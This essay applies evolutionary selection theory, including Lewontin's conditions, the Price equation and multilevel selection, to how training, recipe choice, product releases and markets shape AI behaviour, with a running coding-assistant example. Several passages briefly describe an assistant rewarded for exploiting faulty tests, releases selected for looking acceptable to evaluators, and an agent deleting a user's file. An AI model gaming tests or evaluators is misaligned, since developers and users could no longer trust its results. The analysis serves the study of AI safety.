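# Levels of selection in AI development: gradients, training recipes, releases and markets

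## What selection means and where it happens in AI development

Selection is a process that keeps, copies or strengthens some variants more than others because of how they differ. Biologists developed the idea for living things, but it applies equally to software, working methods and companies. Several selection processes act on a modern AI system at once. A training algorithm adjusts the system many thousands of times, researchers choose which way of training to repeat, and product teams choose which version to offer the public. Customers and investors determine which companies can afford to build the next one. Each process selects among a different kind of unit, and that kind of unit is the level of selection. AI systems have become much better at finishing long tasks, and which level contributed most to this improvement matters to anyone who wants to predict or prevent the next change.

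### Lewontin's three conditions

The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation). The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population changes. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory, though he offers two reformulations. "Fitness" here means only a unit's contribution to the next round, so a low-quality unit that spreads quickly has high fitness.

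Lewontin deliberately left a good deal out of the list. It specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so traits can pass through culture as well as genes. It does not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster still makes up a growing share of the total. Because the list is not limited to organisms, it can apply to molecules, populations, whole ecosystems and AI systems. But Lewontin warned that biologists had a superabundance of theory about selection on units other than the individual and almost no direct evidence for it. The fact that the three conditions could hold at some level does not show that much selection happens there.

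Selection has made some populations of German cockroaches, a common kitchen pest, avoid glucose. For years, pest controllers used baits that mixed insecticide with glucose, a sugar that ordinary cockroaches eat in quantity. Some cockroaches carried a variant of a single gene that makes glucose trigger their bitter-taste neurons. They refused the bait, survived, and passed the variant on. *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes* (Jensen, Wada-Katsumata et al., 2017) reports that in several populations the aversion became so strong that even insects starved for 48 hours reject concentrated glucose.

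No cockroach knows anything about insecticide, and nobody designed this behaviour, though from the outside it looks like an animal recognising a trap. The people who laid the bait wanted the opposite. The aversion helps only where there is bait. Jensen and colleagues stocked 48 cages with equal numbers of glucose-averse and ordinary cockroaches, used no insecticide, and waited a year. On all four diets, including plain rodent chow with hardly any glucose, the ordinary type ended up more common than expected if the two types were equally fit. The aversion also interferes with courtship. Males attract females with sugary secretions, and *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests* describes how these put glucose-averse females off. Biologists call this kind of change a correlated trait, meaning one that comes along with the selected trait without being selected for itself.

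The same thing can happen to AI agents. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had twenty of them do arithmetic with five-digit numbers. All twenty ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In the first market, an agent earned 100 units for any answer and paid a fine of 500 for a wrong one. The program replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Over 25 rounds, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94%, although the agents had no memory, got no feedback and were never told the payment rule.

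In the second market, agents paid one unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) they wrote and nothing for wrong answers. An agent writing the starting average of 309 tokens would go bankrupt in about five rounds. Average output fell to 160 tokens, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that write less also reason less.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a control in which they removed two agents at random each round, with no payments and no bankruptcies. Accuracy in the control rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to suggest that the rewording itself tends to produce more careful prompts. Some of the climb to 94% may therefore not be due to selection. The fall to 10% is clearer evidence of selection, because accuracy moved in the opposite direction from the control.

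### Goal-achieving behaviour

A system shows goal-achieving behaviour when it carries a task through many steps to an outcome and adjusts when obstacles arise. An observer can check this without examining the system's internals. For example, the observer can ask a coding assistant to fix a bug, take away a software library it needs, and see whether the assistant finds another method and whether the program works at the end.

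This does not establish anything about inner motives. The cockroach avoids poison without having that as a goal, and an AI system might finish tasks because of a general drive to finish them, a drive to score well, or many habits that together produce the same result. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes an AI as motivated only as a way to predict its outputs from its inputs, without claiming that anything shaped like a motive exists inside. A "motivation" in this sense can be as small as wanting a closing bracket after an opening one. Systems with different motivations can behave identically throughout training and then differently in a new situation, so the question of inner goals matters a great deal, but answering it takes evidence other than a finished task.

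Capability, by contrast, is what a system could do, and a system may be able to finish a job that it usually abandons. The arithmetic agents show the difference, since the same model got 94% of answers right under prompts from one market and 10% under prompts from the other. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish an agent's capabilities from its dispositions, or character traits. They add that the two are not always independent, since an agent might become more deceptive only once it can deceive reliably.

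Finishing tasks also doesn't make a system selfish, in the biologist's sense of promoting its own spread at the expense of others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will push AI towards traits dangerous to people. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) replies that selection alone doesn't imply this, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. The article discusses warnings about evolvable AI from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control the copying, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in the open without that control. It compares this distinction to its author's earlier contrast between domestication and blind evolution. A good sheepdog, for example, is persistent and resourceful at getting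 sheep into a pen because shepherds decided which dogs to breed.

### One coding assistant at four levels

Suppose a company is building a coding assistant, a language model that reads a software project, edits the files and runs the tests. The trait we will follow is how the assistant responds when a test fails.

A training run is one continuous period of adjusting a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The usual method is gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the score, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve it. Suppose the score, or reward, is the number of tests passed plus a grade from a second model, as in an example from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. The assistant makes many attempts at the same bug. Attempts in which it reads the error message and tries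 again pass more tests, so the update makes trying again more likely. Attempts in which it exploits a faulty test also score well, so the update makes that more likely too.

The company's researchers meanwhile compare training recipes, which are the data, objectives, architecture, settings and environments that define a training run. One recipe has the assistant practise on short exercises, and another on whole projects where a fix takes dozens of steps. The researchers train a small model with each recipe and test both models on bugs that neither has seen. The second model does better, so they use its recipe for the big run. Selection has again favoured persistence, but this time people made the choice using a benchmark, and no gradient compared the two recipes.

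The next level is the release, a model offered to users with its instructions, tools, permissions and limits. Much of an assistant's persistence at a task comes not from the weights but from the harness, the software that manages the model's context, tools and repeated steps. A product team might test one version that stops after three failures and asks for help, and another that keeps working through the night. If trial users prefer the second version but it deletes someone's configuration file, the team might release it with a rule that it must ask before deleting anything.

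An assistant that learned to exploit the faulty tests may fail the developers' checks, so a habit that was rewarded in training can prevent its release. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats this conflict between training and release as useful but also risky, because the same checks favour any system that is good at looking acceptable to the people who run them.

A firm is a company that develops or sells such systems. Customers compare the assistant with its rivals and switch subscriptions. Firms that gain revenue and investment can buy more computing power and train again, while the others cut back, copy the leader or close.

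| Level | What varies | Criterion | Who or what applies it | Length of a round | Variants compared | What the next round inherits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours in a training run | Attempts at a task | Reward, or error in prediction | The training algorithm, using a score that engineers chose | Seconds to hours per update | Several to dozens of attempts per task, across many tasks | Adjusted weights |
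| Training recipes | Data, objectives, architecture, settings, environments | Benchmark scores, cost, researchers' judgement | Researchers and their managers | Days to months | Dozens or hundreds of small runs, very few large ones | Recipes, code, data, sometimes weights |
| Releases | Model version, instructions, harness, permissions, limits | Launch tests, user trials, usage | Product and safety teams | Weeks to months | A handful | Weights, harness code, instructions, usage records |
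| Firms | Products, prices, routines, research bets | Revenue and investment | Customers and investors, with nobody in charge | Months to years | A handful of leading developers, many smaller firms | Money, staff, routines, computing power |

The durations and counts are rough orders of magnitude and differ between companies, but selection happens far more often at the lower levels. A training run can go through thousands of rounds before a product team completes one, and a market gets only a few rounds in a decade, with few competitors to choose among. But a choice at a higher level also affects everything below it. When a company drops a training recipe, for example, it loses every behaviour that only that recipe would have produced.

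Heredity is looser in AI development than in biology. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) models it as further training from a parent checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights), reuse of data and transfer of architecture, with new data mixes and objectives as the source of variation. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which applies Lewontin's conditions to the industry, notes that developers base their next models on their successful systems and that rival companies imitate those systems. This imitation is horizontal transmission, and it makes a trait's survival less dependent on the survival of the company that invented it. For example, a firm could discover how to train a persistent assistant, publish the method and go bankrupt, and other firms would still use the method.

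### Development or evolution?

Hammond and colleagues instead liken gradient descent on an individual agent to the biological development of a single organism. Developers, consumers and regulators determine which models people use, copy or ban, and Hammond and colleagues liken their choices to the evolutionary forces that govern an organism's survival and replication. On this view, the coding assistant develops during its training run, and evolution happens at the other three levels.

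The comparison with development has much to support it, since a training run usually works on one model from start to finish, not on a population of assistants in which some die and others breed. Yet Hammond and colleagues also call gradient descent the "most salient selection pressure" in the construction of today's most powerful systems, and they list replacement by developers and users after deployment among the pressures that could matter more in future. So even for them, the comparison does not rule out treating gradient descent as a form of selection. In biology, development itself can be described as selection. Lewontin observed that different cell types in a growing body divide at different rates, so that in the broadest sense the body's shape results from selection among cells. Whether gradient descent strictly meets Lewontin's three conditions is disputed, but for sorting out causes,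 it is enough that it strengthens some behaviours over others according to a criterion.

Regulators appear in that comparison but have no row in the table because they rarely pick among variants themselves. A law requiring a safety test before launch changes the criterion for releases, and a ban removes a variant.

The four levels are an analytical division, and their borders blur. Biologists had the same trouble, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* distinguishes several questions under that one heading. If a company keeps training its assistant while customers use it, the training run and the release overlap. If every copy of the assistant reads from and writes to a shared memory, some notes will spread and others will vanish without a change to the weights or a new release. The prompts in the arithmetic market are also hard to classify, because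 they vary like releases and go bankrupt like firms.

Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. Lewontin describes a mutant particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* that spreads at the expense of its normal counterpart inside the cell, but kills any fungus that carries only the mutant. Selection among the particles therefore favours the mutant, while selection among the fungi favours the normal form. Similarly, training rewards the coding assistant's habit of exploiting faulty tests, but customers don't want it. The fate of such a habit depends on how strong each process is. Biologists compare the processes using the Price equation, an accounting identity that splits the change in a trait's population average into a part due to selection and a part due to change in the units themselves.

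## How to divide a change in behaviour among levels

George Price published his equation in 1970 and extended it to groups two years later. By then many biologists had rejected the idea of selection among groups, partly because it had little mathematical support. One of the doubters was W. D. Hamilton, who had explained how traits that help relatives can evolve. Sober (2008) recounts in *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection* that Hamilton retracted his objection after Price's work. Hamilton came to see the equation as a "formal separation of levels of selection". Shelton and Michod (2020) quote this phrase in *Group and individual selection during evolutionary transitions in individuality* but reply that the situation is not so simple. The same equation can divide a rise in an AI system's persistence among training, recipes, releases and firms, but the same difficulty arises.

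### Deriving the equation

The derivation requires a population at two moments and a record of which later units descend from which earlier ones. *Price's equation made clear* gives each parent a label, a share of the population and a number for the trait. Here the parents are releases with equal usage. Each release has a trait value z and a fitness w, the factor by which its usage multiplies in one round, so a release with w = 1.2 grows its usage by a fifth. At the end of the round, a successor with trait value z + Δz takes over the release's users, where Δz is the change from parent to successor.

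Suppose mean fitness is 1, so total usage stays constant. If total usage changes, one first divides every w by the mean. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change* explains that otherwise a change in population size would distort the average trait.

Write E for an average over releases. The mean trait at the start is E(z). At the end, each successor counts in proportion to its usage, so the new mean is

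E(w(z + Δz)) = E(wz) + E(wΔz).

Subtracting the old mean gives the change:

Δz̄ = E(wz) − E(z) + E(wΔz).

Because E(w) = 1, E(z) is the same as E(w)E(z), and E(wz) − E(w)E(z) is the definition of the covariance of w and z. The result is the Price equation:

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z) + E(wΔz).

The covariance is positive when releases with more of the trait also gain more users. It measures the change due to selection, and would equal the whole change if every successor were identical to its parent. The transmission term, E(wΔz), measures how the units change between rounds. It weights each change by usage, so a large improvement to a release that nearly everyone abandons adds almost nothing. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, points out that the trait can also be yes-or-no. If releases that ask before deleting files score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is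 the proportion that ask.

Now sort the releases into firms of equal size. Let Z be the mean trait of a firm's releases, and W their mean fitness. The covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(w,z) = Cov(W,Z) + E[Cov(w,z) within each firm].

Cov(W,Z) measures whether firms with more persistent products grow faster. The other part compares each release only with other releases from the same firm, then averages the result over firms. Price, Hamilton and others read these two parts as group selection and individual selection.

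### Two firms with two releases each

In this example with invented numbers, firms A and B start with equal usage, and each has two equally popular releases. The trait z is the share of long tasks that a release finishes unaided.

| Release | Tasks finished (z) | Usage growth (w) | Tasks finished by successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B1 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
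| B2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The mean of z is 0.50 and the mean of w is 1. Firm A averages 0.3 for z and 0.7 for w, and firm B averages 0.7 and 1.3. Each firm therefore differs from the overall mean by 0.2 in z and 0.3 in w, in the same direction, so the covariance between firms is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Within each firm, each release differs from the firm's mean by 0.1 on both measures, so the covariance within firms is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Selection adds 0.07 in total, and on this reading six-sevenths of it comes from firm B outgrowing firm A.

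The share of long tasks that each successor finishes is 0.10 higher than its parent's, so the transmission term is 0.10 and the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.67. Multiplying each successor's score by its parent's usage growth, adding the four products and dividing by four also gives 0.67.

Part of that 0.10 also comes from selection. Suppose researchers tried two training recipes before building each successor. Practice on short exercises raised the score by 0.04, practice on whole projects raised it by 0.10, and they kept the whole-project recipe. Applying the equation again, this time to the recipes, separates the effect of choosing a recipe from the effect of training. The rejected recipe has a fitness of 0 and the chosen one a fitness of 2, so mean fitness is again 1. Each fitness is 1 away from that mean, and each gain is 0.03 away from the average gain of 0.07, so the covariance between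 fitness and gain is 1 × 0.03 = 0.03. Training with an average recipe accounts for 0.07 of the improvement, and choosing the better recipe accounts for the other 0.03.

Of the total rise of 0.17, training contributed 0.07, selection between firms 0.06, the choice of recipe 0.03 and selection between releases within firms 0.01. One could divide the 0.07 from training further, down to the updates inside a training run, and the biologist Steven Frank has derived learning rules from the Price equation.

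The division into 0.07 and 0.03 depends on measuring the candidates after training, when the researchers chose between them. Both candidates began as copies of the same parent, so before training they had the same z and there was nothing to select. Anyone who measured them then would find a covariance of zero and attribute the entire 0.10 to training.

The division also depends on which candidates one counts. Suppose the researchers had also tried a third recipe, found that it gained only 0.01, and dropped it. The average gain would fall to 0.05 and the share due to choice would rise to 0.05, although the firm would ship the same successor. Estimating what recipe choice contributes therefore requires a record of the failed experiments as well as the successful one.

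### Contextual analysis reverses the verdict

In this example, firm B might be growing faster than firm A only because it owns the two better releases. If users choose each release on its own merits and don't care who makes it, B will still outgrow A, Cov(W,Z) will be positive, and firms will seem to dominate selection.

In Sober's standard example, one herd consists entirely of fast zebras and another entirely of slow ones, and the fast herd is less likely to die out. All the variation in fitness lies between the herds, so the Price split attributes all of the change to group selection. But lions may be catching slow zebras one at a time. In that case, the fast herd's success is what the biologist George Williams called a fortuitous benefit and Okasha calls a cross-level by-product.

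Contextual analysis, a technique that Heisler and Damuth brought into biology from the social sciences in 1987, tries to remove such by-products. It treats the average of the group as a second trait of each member, in the way that a pupil has both a test score and a school with a certain average score. A regression then estimates how fitness depends on each of the two while holding the other fixed:

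w = a + β₁z + β₂Z.

If β₂ is zero, knowing the group adds nothing to a prediction from the member's own trait, and Heisler and Damuth would say that no group selection is taking place. The selection part of the Price equation becomes

Cov(w,z) = β₁Var(z) + β₂Var(Z),

where Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

In the two-firm example, moving from one release to its better sibling raises z by 0.2 and w by 0.2, so β₁ = 1. Moving from firm A to firm B raises average z by 0.4 and average w by 0.6, which is 0.2 more than expected from β₁ alone. Dividing this extra 0.2 by the 0.4 difference in average z gives β₂ = 0.5. The variance of z across the four releases is 0.05, and the variance of the firm averages is 0.04. Contextual analysis therefore assigns 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 to releases and 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 to firms. The total is still 0.07, but most of it is now assigned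 to releases.

The two methods divide 0.03 of the total in the same way. Both attribute the 0.01 that comes from competition between siblings to selection between releases, and the 0.02 that a release's own trait can't predict to selection between firms. They differ on the remaining 0.04, which arises because better releases cluster in firm B. The Price split counts it as selection between firms because it appears as a difference in the firms' growth rates. Contextual analysis counts it as selection between releases because each release would have grown that much in either firm.

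Contextual analysis looks clearly better for the zebra example, but it can't handle the pure case, in which every zebra in a herd runs at the same speed. A zebra's own speed then equals its herd's average, and no regression can separate the two. Shelton and Michod ran into this problem with groups of identical cells. Separating the effects requires a few slow zebras in the fast herd. If lions catch them as often as they catch slow zebras in other herds, the herd makes no difference. If lions choose a herd by its average speed, a possibility that Sober raised elsewhere, the slow zebras benefit from being in a fast herd, and the group has a real effect.

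Sober and David Sloan Wilson tried instead to repair the Price split by counting only groups whose members affect one another's fitness, which excludes zebras that lions hunt one by one. Shelton and Michod object that a minute interaction could then change the result from no group selection to very strong group selection. In the two-firm example, the 0.04 would be attributed to releases if β₂ were exactly zero, but to the firms if a brand name won them even a handful of users.

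### Cases that trip up each method

Contextual analysis goes wrong in the opposite situation. Suppose that long contracts lock in each firm's customers, so each firm's total usage stays constant and users only switch between its two releases. The weaker release in each firm has w = 0.9 and the stronger has w = 1.1. Neither firm grows at the other's expense, so there seems to be no selection between them. Biologists call this soft selection. Contextual analysis still assigns −0.04 to firms, because a release with a given score does worse when its sibling is better.

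| How usage grows | Price: firms | Price: releases | Contextual: firms | Contextual: releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original example | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Each release grows on its own merits alone | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Each firm's total usage stays constant | 0 | 0.01 | −0.04 | 0.05 |

Another awkward case, devised by Okasha and discussed in *Identifying Causes of Social Evolution* (Thies and Watson, 2021), involves genes. Most animals carry two copies of each gene, and usually either copy is equally likely to end up in an egg or sperm cell. Suppose variant A cheats. Animals with two A copies produce four egg or sperm cells, animals with one A and one B produce three, and animals with two B copies produce two. In the mixed animals, A gets into two of the three cells. Every A copy then leaves two descendants and every B copy leaves one, regardless of the copy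 it is paired with. Contextual analysis therefore finds no selection among the animals, although the AA animals are twice as fertile as the BB animals. The Price split finds selection at both levels, as most biologists would expect.

The neighbour approach is a compromise that relates a member's fitness to its own trait and to the average trait of the *other* members. For the original two firms, it gives 0.0625 to releases and 0.0075 to firms, a third answer for the same four releases. In *Multilevel Selection and the Partitioning of Covariance* (2004), Okasha compared three techniques and found none wholly satisfactory.

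Thies and Watson trace the conflict to different assumptions about causes. Contextual analysis assumes that a trait helps its owner by a fixed amount, regardless of who else is in the group. The Price split assumes that the trait determines how well its owner competes against others in its group. Either assumption can be true, and they argue that only an experiment can show which one is.

Thies and Watson use the example of the water strider, an insect that lives on the surface of ponds. Aggressive males get more matings, but females leave patches where the males are too aggressive, so every male there loses out. They propose stopping the females from leaving, which removes the effect on the patch as a whole. Contextual analysis is the better model if a male's success then depends only on his own aggression, and the Price split is better if it still depends on his rivals.

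A comparable experiment on the two firms would offer all four releases in a shop that hides the maker's name and allows no company-wide contracts. This would remove any advantage from B's brand. The experimenter would then check whether a release still loses users when its sibling improves.

Shelton and Michod suggest another comparison, which they developed for volvocine algae, a family that includes both single cells and colonies. They ask how fit a cell would be if it had the same traits but lived outside its colony, and call this its counterfactual fitness. The difference between its actual and counterfactual fitness measures what the colony contributes. They conclude that at least three kinds of selection can operate at once: selection within groups, selection that would favour the same individuals without any groups, and selection that depends on the group. If the regression identifies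 the causes correctly, these correspond to the 0.01, the 0.04 and the 0.02 in the example. Reporting all three seems better than reporting either pair of numbers, because it shows the disputed 0.04 separately.

Okasha at first judged contextual analysis preferable on balance, but his later book, *Evolution and the Levels of Selection*, was more cautious. In a review, Kaplan quotes the book's conclusion that "there cannot be a fully general solution" to the problem of dividing evolutionary change by its causes when group fitness is the average fitness of the members. The right division depends on how fitness arises in the particular case, so nobody can choose the method from the numbers alone. Kaplan agrees but thinks Okasha should have taken the lesson further, since the book contains few biological details and little about how to estimate the quantities in a wild population.

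### Counting users or counting firms

So far, a firm's fitness has meant the growth in usage of its releases. Biologists call this multilevel selection 1 (MLS1), in which a group's fitness is the number of members it contributes to the next round. In multilevel selection 2 (MLS2), a group's fitness is the number of new groups it leaves. Applied to AI developers, MLS2 tracks the survival and founding of firms instead of the usage of their systems.

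Under MLS2, there is no selection between firms in this example. Firm A has lost 30% of its usage, but both firms survive, and each leaves one firm, itself. The average for A's users rises from 0.30 to about 0.41, and for B's users from 0.70 to about 0.81. If each firm counts once, the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.61, entirely through the transmission term. The mean over users rises further, to 0.67, because more of them are now with B.

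Suppose instead that A closes and some of B's staff leave to found firm C, taking B's methods with them. A then has no successors and B has two, itself and C. With only two original firms, a single closure can have a large effect. The covariance between the number of successors and the original trait is 1 × 0.2 = 0.20, much larger than any figure in the MLS1 calculation.

*Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation* (Bourrat, 2023) gives an equation for each version of multilevel selection. The MLS1 equation has a term for selection within groups. The MLS2 equation includes the same events in its transmission term, which shows only that the group changed, not which of its members did better. For example, when users of firm B switch from B1 to B2, the switch counts as selection in the MLS1 equation but as a change in firm B in the MLS2 equation.

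Okasha holds that MLS1 and MLS2 are two real processes, each of which either happens or doesn't. He uses them to describe how single-celled organisms evolved into animals and plants. Early on, a clump of cells does well when its cells multiply. Later the clump reproduces as a unit, and its success no longer matches that of its cells, some of which stop reproducing. On his account, evolution has then moved from MLS1 to MLS2.

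Bourrat objects that counting a group's descendant members and counting its descendant groups are two views of one process. A group consists only of its members, so it can't leave descendants unless some of them do, and over the long run the two measures must be linked. If they seem independent, the observer either doesn't know the link or has measured the two over different periods or in different environments. To separate them, Bourrat has to imagine groups that can grow forever without any disadvantage. One kind leaves two groups, each three times its size, and another leaves three groups, each twice its size. Both multiply their members sixfold, but the second produces more groups. He thinks few living things come close to this, with species as a possible exception.

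Bourrat's argument is persuasive for cells but weaker for firms, because it requires a group to consist wholly of its members. He accepts that the link between levels otherwise depends on circumstances. A firm also includes staff, cash, contracts and data centres. Investors can keep a firm in business for years while usage of its products falls, and a larger rival can buy a popular product and close the company that made it. Bourrat would answer that such cases involve two partly different populations, and so are not a single process with two levels.

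He still keeps the distinction for practical purposes, because the link between members and groups is sometimes too complicated or too laborious to work out, and counting groups is then the only option. An outsider who can see which AI firms survive but has no usage figures for their releases can do only the MLS2 calculation. The result would be misleading if read as a description of the systems that people use.

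### What the equation cannot do

The Price equation is an identity that follows from the definitions of a mean and a covariance, so it holds for any numbers and no observation could refute it. Okasha notes that the split works just as well for made-up groups. If we put A1 and B2 in one imaginary firm and A2 and B1 in another, both firms average 0.5 for z and 1 for w. Selection between firms is then zero and selection within them is 0.07, although nothing about the releases or their users has changed. The first grouping is better only because A and B are real companies, which we can't learn from the equation.

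The equation also cannot show that users want the trait. Suppose that the more persistent releases are also cheaper, and that users care only about price. The covariance between growth and persistence is still 0.07, though persistence is now only a correlated trait. Contextual analysis has the same weakness. With two firms, β₂ rests on a single comparison, so any other difference between them, such as a bigger sales force at B, would produce the same 0.5. More firms would help, and so would measuring such features directly, though a regression can only adjust for differences that have been measured. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, which covers 19 years of data, uses properties of each group's social network instead of the average of its members.

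*Beyond formal equivalence*, a 2026 review of research on group selection, makes the general point that separate terms in an equation need not correspond to separate causes. Kaplan says more bluntly that a change can always be divided up in some way, so being able to divide it is no evidence of what is causing it.

The equation also covers only one round, and calculating next year's mean requires already knowing next year's growth rates and gains. If B spends its new revenue on a larger training run, the effect of this year's selection between firms will appear next year in the transmission term. Expectations about the market can also affect training within the same round. If the researchers chose the whole-project recipe because they expected customers to pay for persistence, their choice still accounts for 0.03 in the calculation, but without the market they might have kept the short exercises.

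## Selection by gradients within a training run

In the two-firm example, training with an average recipe raised the share of finished tasks by 0.07, and the calculation treated this as a single jump from each release to its successor. Inside a training run, the jump consists of many small changes to the model's weights. Each change follows the same rule:

θ′ = θ + η∇U(θ).

The symbol θ stands for the list of all the weights before the update, and θ′ for the list afterwards. U measures performance, for example as average reward. The gradient, ∇U(θ), contains one number for each weight, which is the rate at which performance would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The step size η is a small positive number that the engineers choose. If the gradient for a weight is 0.5 and η is 0.01, the weight rises by 0.005. If the gradient is −2, the weight falls by 0.02. Textbooks usually put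 a minus sign in front of η because they measure error, which should go down, instead of performance.

Computing the exact gradient would require all the training data at every step, so engineers estimate it from a small random batch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent, and the random choice of batch adds noise to each step. Many training runs also use momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps. Adam, a popular algorithm, combines momentum with a separate step size for each weight, which is smaller where recent gradients have been large.

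### Does gradient descent count as selection?

Lewontin's conditions for natural selection require a population whose members differ, but ordinary gradient descent has only one set of weights, so no variants compete or get culled. The algorithm could be said to select among the small steps it might take, but only in a very loose sense, because it never tries the alternatives.

In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) connects the two processes by starting with a population and shrinking it. The population consists of many copies of a model that has a single weight, set slightly differently in each copy, and the better performers multiply faster. The selection term of the Price equation is Cov(w,θ), the covariance between fitness w and the weight θ. It equals the variance of the weight times f, the slope of the best-fit straight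 line through a plot of fitness against the weight. If the variance is 0.01 and the slope is 3, selection moves the average weight by 0.03.

With many weights, the variance becomes a table of variances and covariances, M, and f becomes a list of slopes. Frank calls M the metric and f the force. The transmission term, which records changes in the copies themselves, becomes the bias b. Adding random noise ξ gives the force-metric-bias law:

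Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

As the copies cluster more tightly around their average, the slope of the line approaches the gradient at that average, and a single list of weights can represent the whole population. If M equals η for every weight and both b and ξ are zero, the law becomes the gradient update. Random batches make ξ nonzero, momentum makes b nonzero, and Adam changes M by giving each weight its own step size.

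This argument uses M for two different things. In a real population, M shrinks as the copies become more alike, and selection stops once they are identical. Gradient descent keeps moving because the engineers set M themselves. Frank himself calls the law a mathematical structure and "not an empirical hypothesis". It shows that a gradient step has the same form as a response to selection, not that gradient descent contains a hidden population. Gradient descent also does not have the slowdown that Frank describes in populations, where strong selection uses up the variation it depends on, and improvement in the same direction slows until mutation restores that variation.

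The philosopher Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, accepts the unification but calls it "taxonomic rather than generative" because it labels the parts of an algorithm without specifying what kind of evolution, if any, would carry the algorithm out. Under Grimmer's own stricter test, stochastic gradient descent counts as a simulation of asexual evolution if one adds noise of a particular size, which depends on the mutation rate and on how the population's variance is changing. Adam counts only after its momentum is altered. Grimmer also describes earlier work by Whitelam and colleagues, who mutated a network's weights at random and accepted or rejected each mutation according to its result, a procedure that approximates gradient descent with noise.

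Two processes with the same form can still produce different things. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that natural selection and gradient descent differ in how much information they can store. The genetic instructions for building a human had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, take up roughly a thousand times as much space at two bytes each, and every update can adjust all of them. The supplement suggests that the small genome favoured simple solutions. Genes that produce real friendliness are a simple way to make an animal look friendly, whereas a network has room for a vast number of separate conversational habits. Although the difference in storage is a fact, this explanation of human friendliness is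 a conjecture about our ancestors.

### Imitation and reinforcement

During pretraining, a model learns to predict human-written text, and U is the average log-probability it assigns to the token that actually comes next. U does not depend on the model's own attempts at a task. If the text shows a programmer trying again or giving up after a failed test, the update makes the model more likely to do the same in that context. Fine-tuning on demonstrations works the same way, with hand-picked examples. A model can therefore learn persistence by imitation, but only because persistent people (or models) wrote the text it imitates.

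In reinforcement learning on outcomes, the model makes its own attempts and a program scores the results. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. *PRIOR* (2026) describes a small run in which each of 32 updates used 512 questions with five attempts at each, for a total of 81,920 attempts. The model could zoom into images and run code, up to eight times per attempt. The score did not depend on how often it used these tools, so any change in tool use came from its effect on the final answer.

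Suppose one of the five attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, and the other four earn 0. The average is 0.2, so the success is 0.8 above it and each failure is 0.2 below. The update raises the probability of the successful attempt and lowers that of the others. If all five succeed or all five fail, no attempt differs from the average and the question contributes nothing to the update. The analysis of GRPO in *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore covers only groups with at least one success and one failure.

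The objection about missing populations is much weaker here, because the attempts differ, earn different scores, and have unequal effects on later attempts. Heredity is still unusual, because the algorithm copies none of the attempts. It discards all five after the update, and they affect later attempts only by changing the weights, which makes similar attempts more or less likely.

### Three strategies under an idealised update

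Return to the coding assistant and suppose that it has three ways of dealing with a difficult bug. It can ask the user, stop halfway or finish unaided. An idealised update multiplies the probability π(a) of each strategy by a factor that grows with its reward r(a):

π′(a) ∝ π(a)exp(ηr(a)).

The sign ∝ means that one then rescales the results to add up to 1. Frank writes natural selection in the same form, with a type's growth rate in place of ηr(a). With η = 1, the probabilities change as follows.

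| Strategy | Reward | At the start | After 1 update | After 3 updates | After 5 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user | 0.4 | 50% | 48% | 33% | 17% |
| Stop halfway | 0.1 | 30% | 21% | 8% | 2% |
| Finish unaided | 0.9 | 20% | 31% | 59% | 81% |

Each round multiplies the probability of finishing unaided, relative to that of asking the user, by e^0.5, or about 1.65. This result depends on the rewards. If the engineers swapped the scores for asking and finishing, five updates would lead the assistant to ask the user 96% of the time.

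All of the change in this example is selection in the sense of the Price equation, because the strategies themselves stay the same and the transmission term is therefore zero. A strategy whose frequency starts at zero stays at zero, however well it would have scored. Under the formula, a very rare one would eventually become dominant, but a real run can reinforce it only after sampling it. If the assistant finished unaided once in 1,000 attempts, only about one in 200 groups of five attempts would contain an example.

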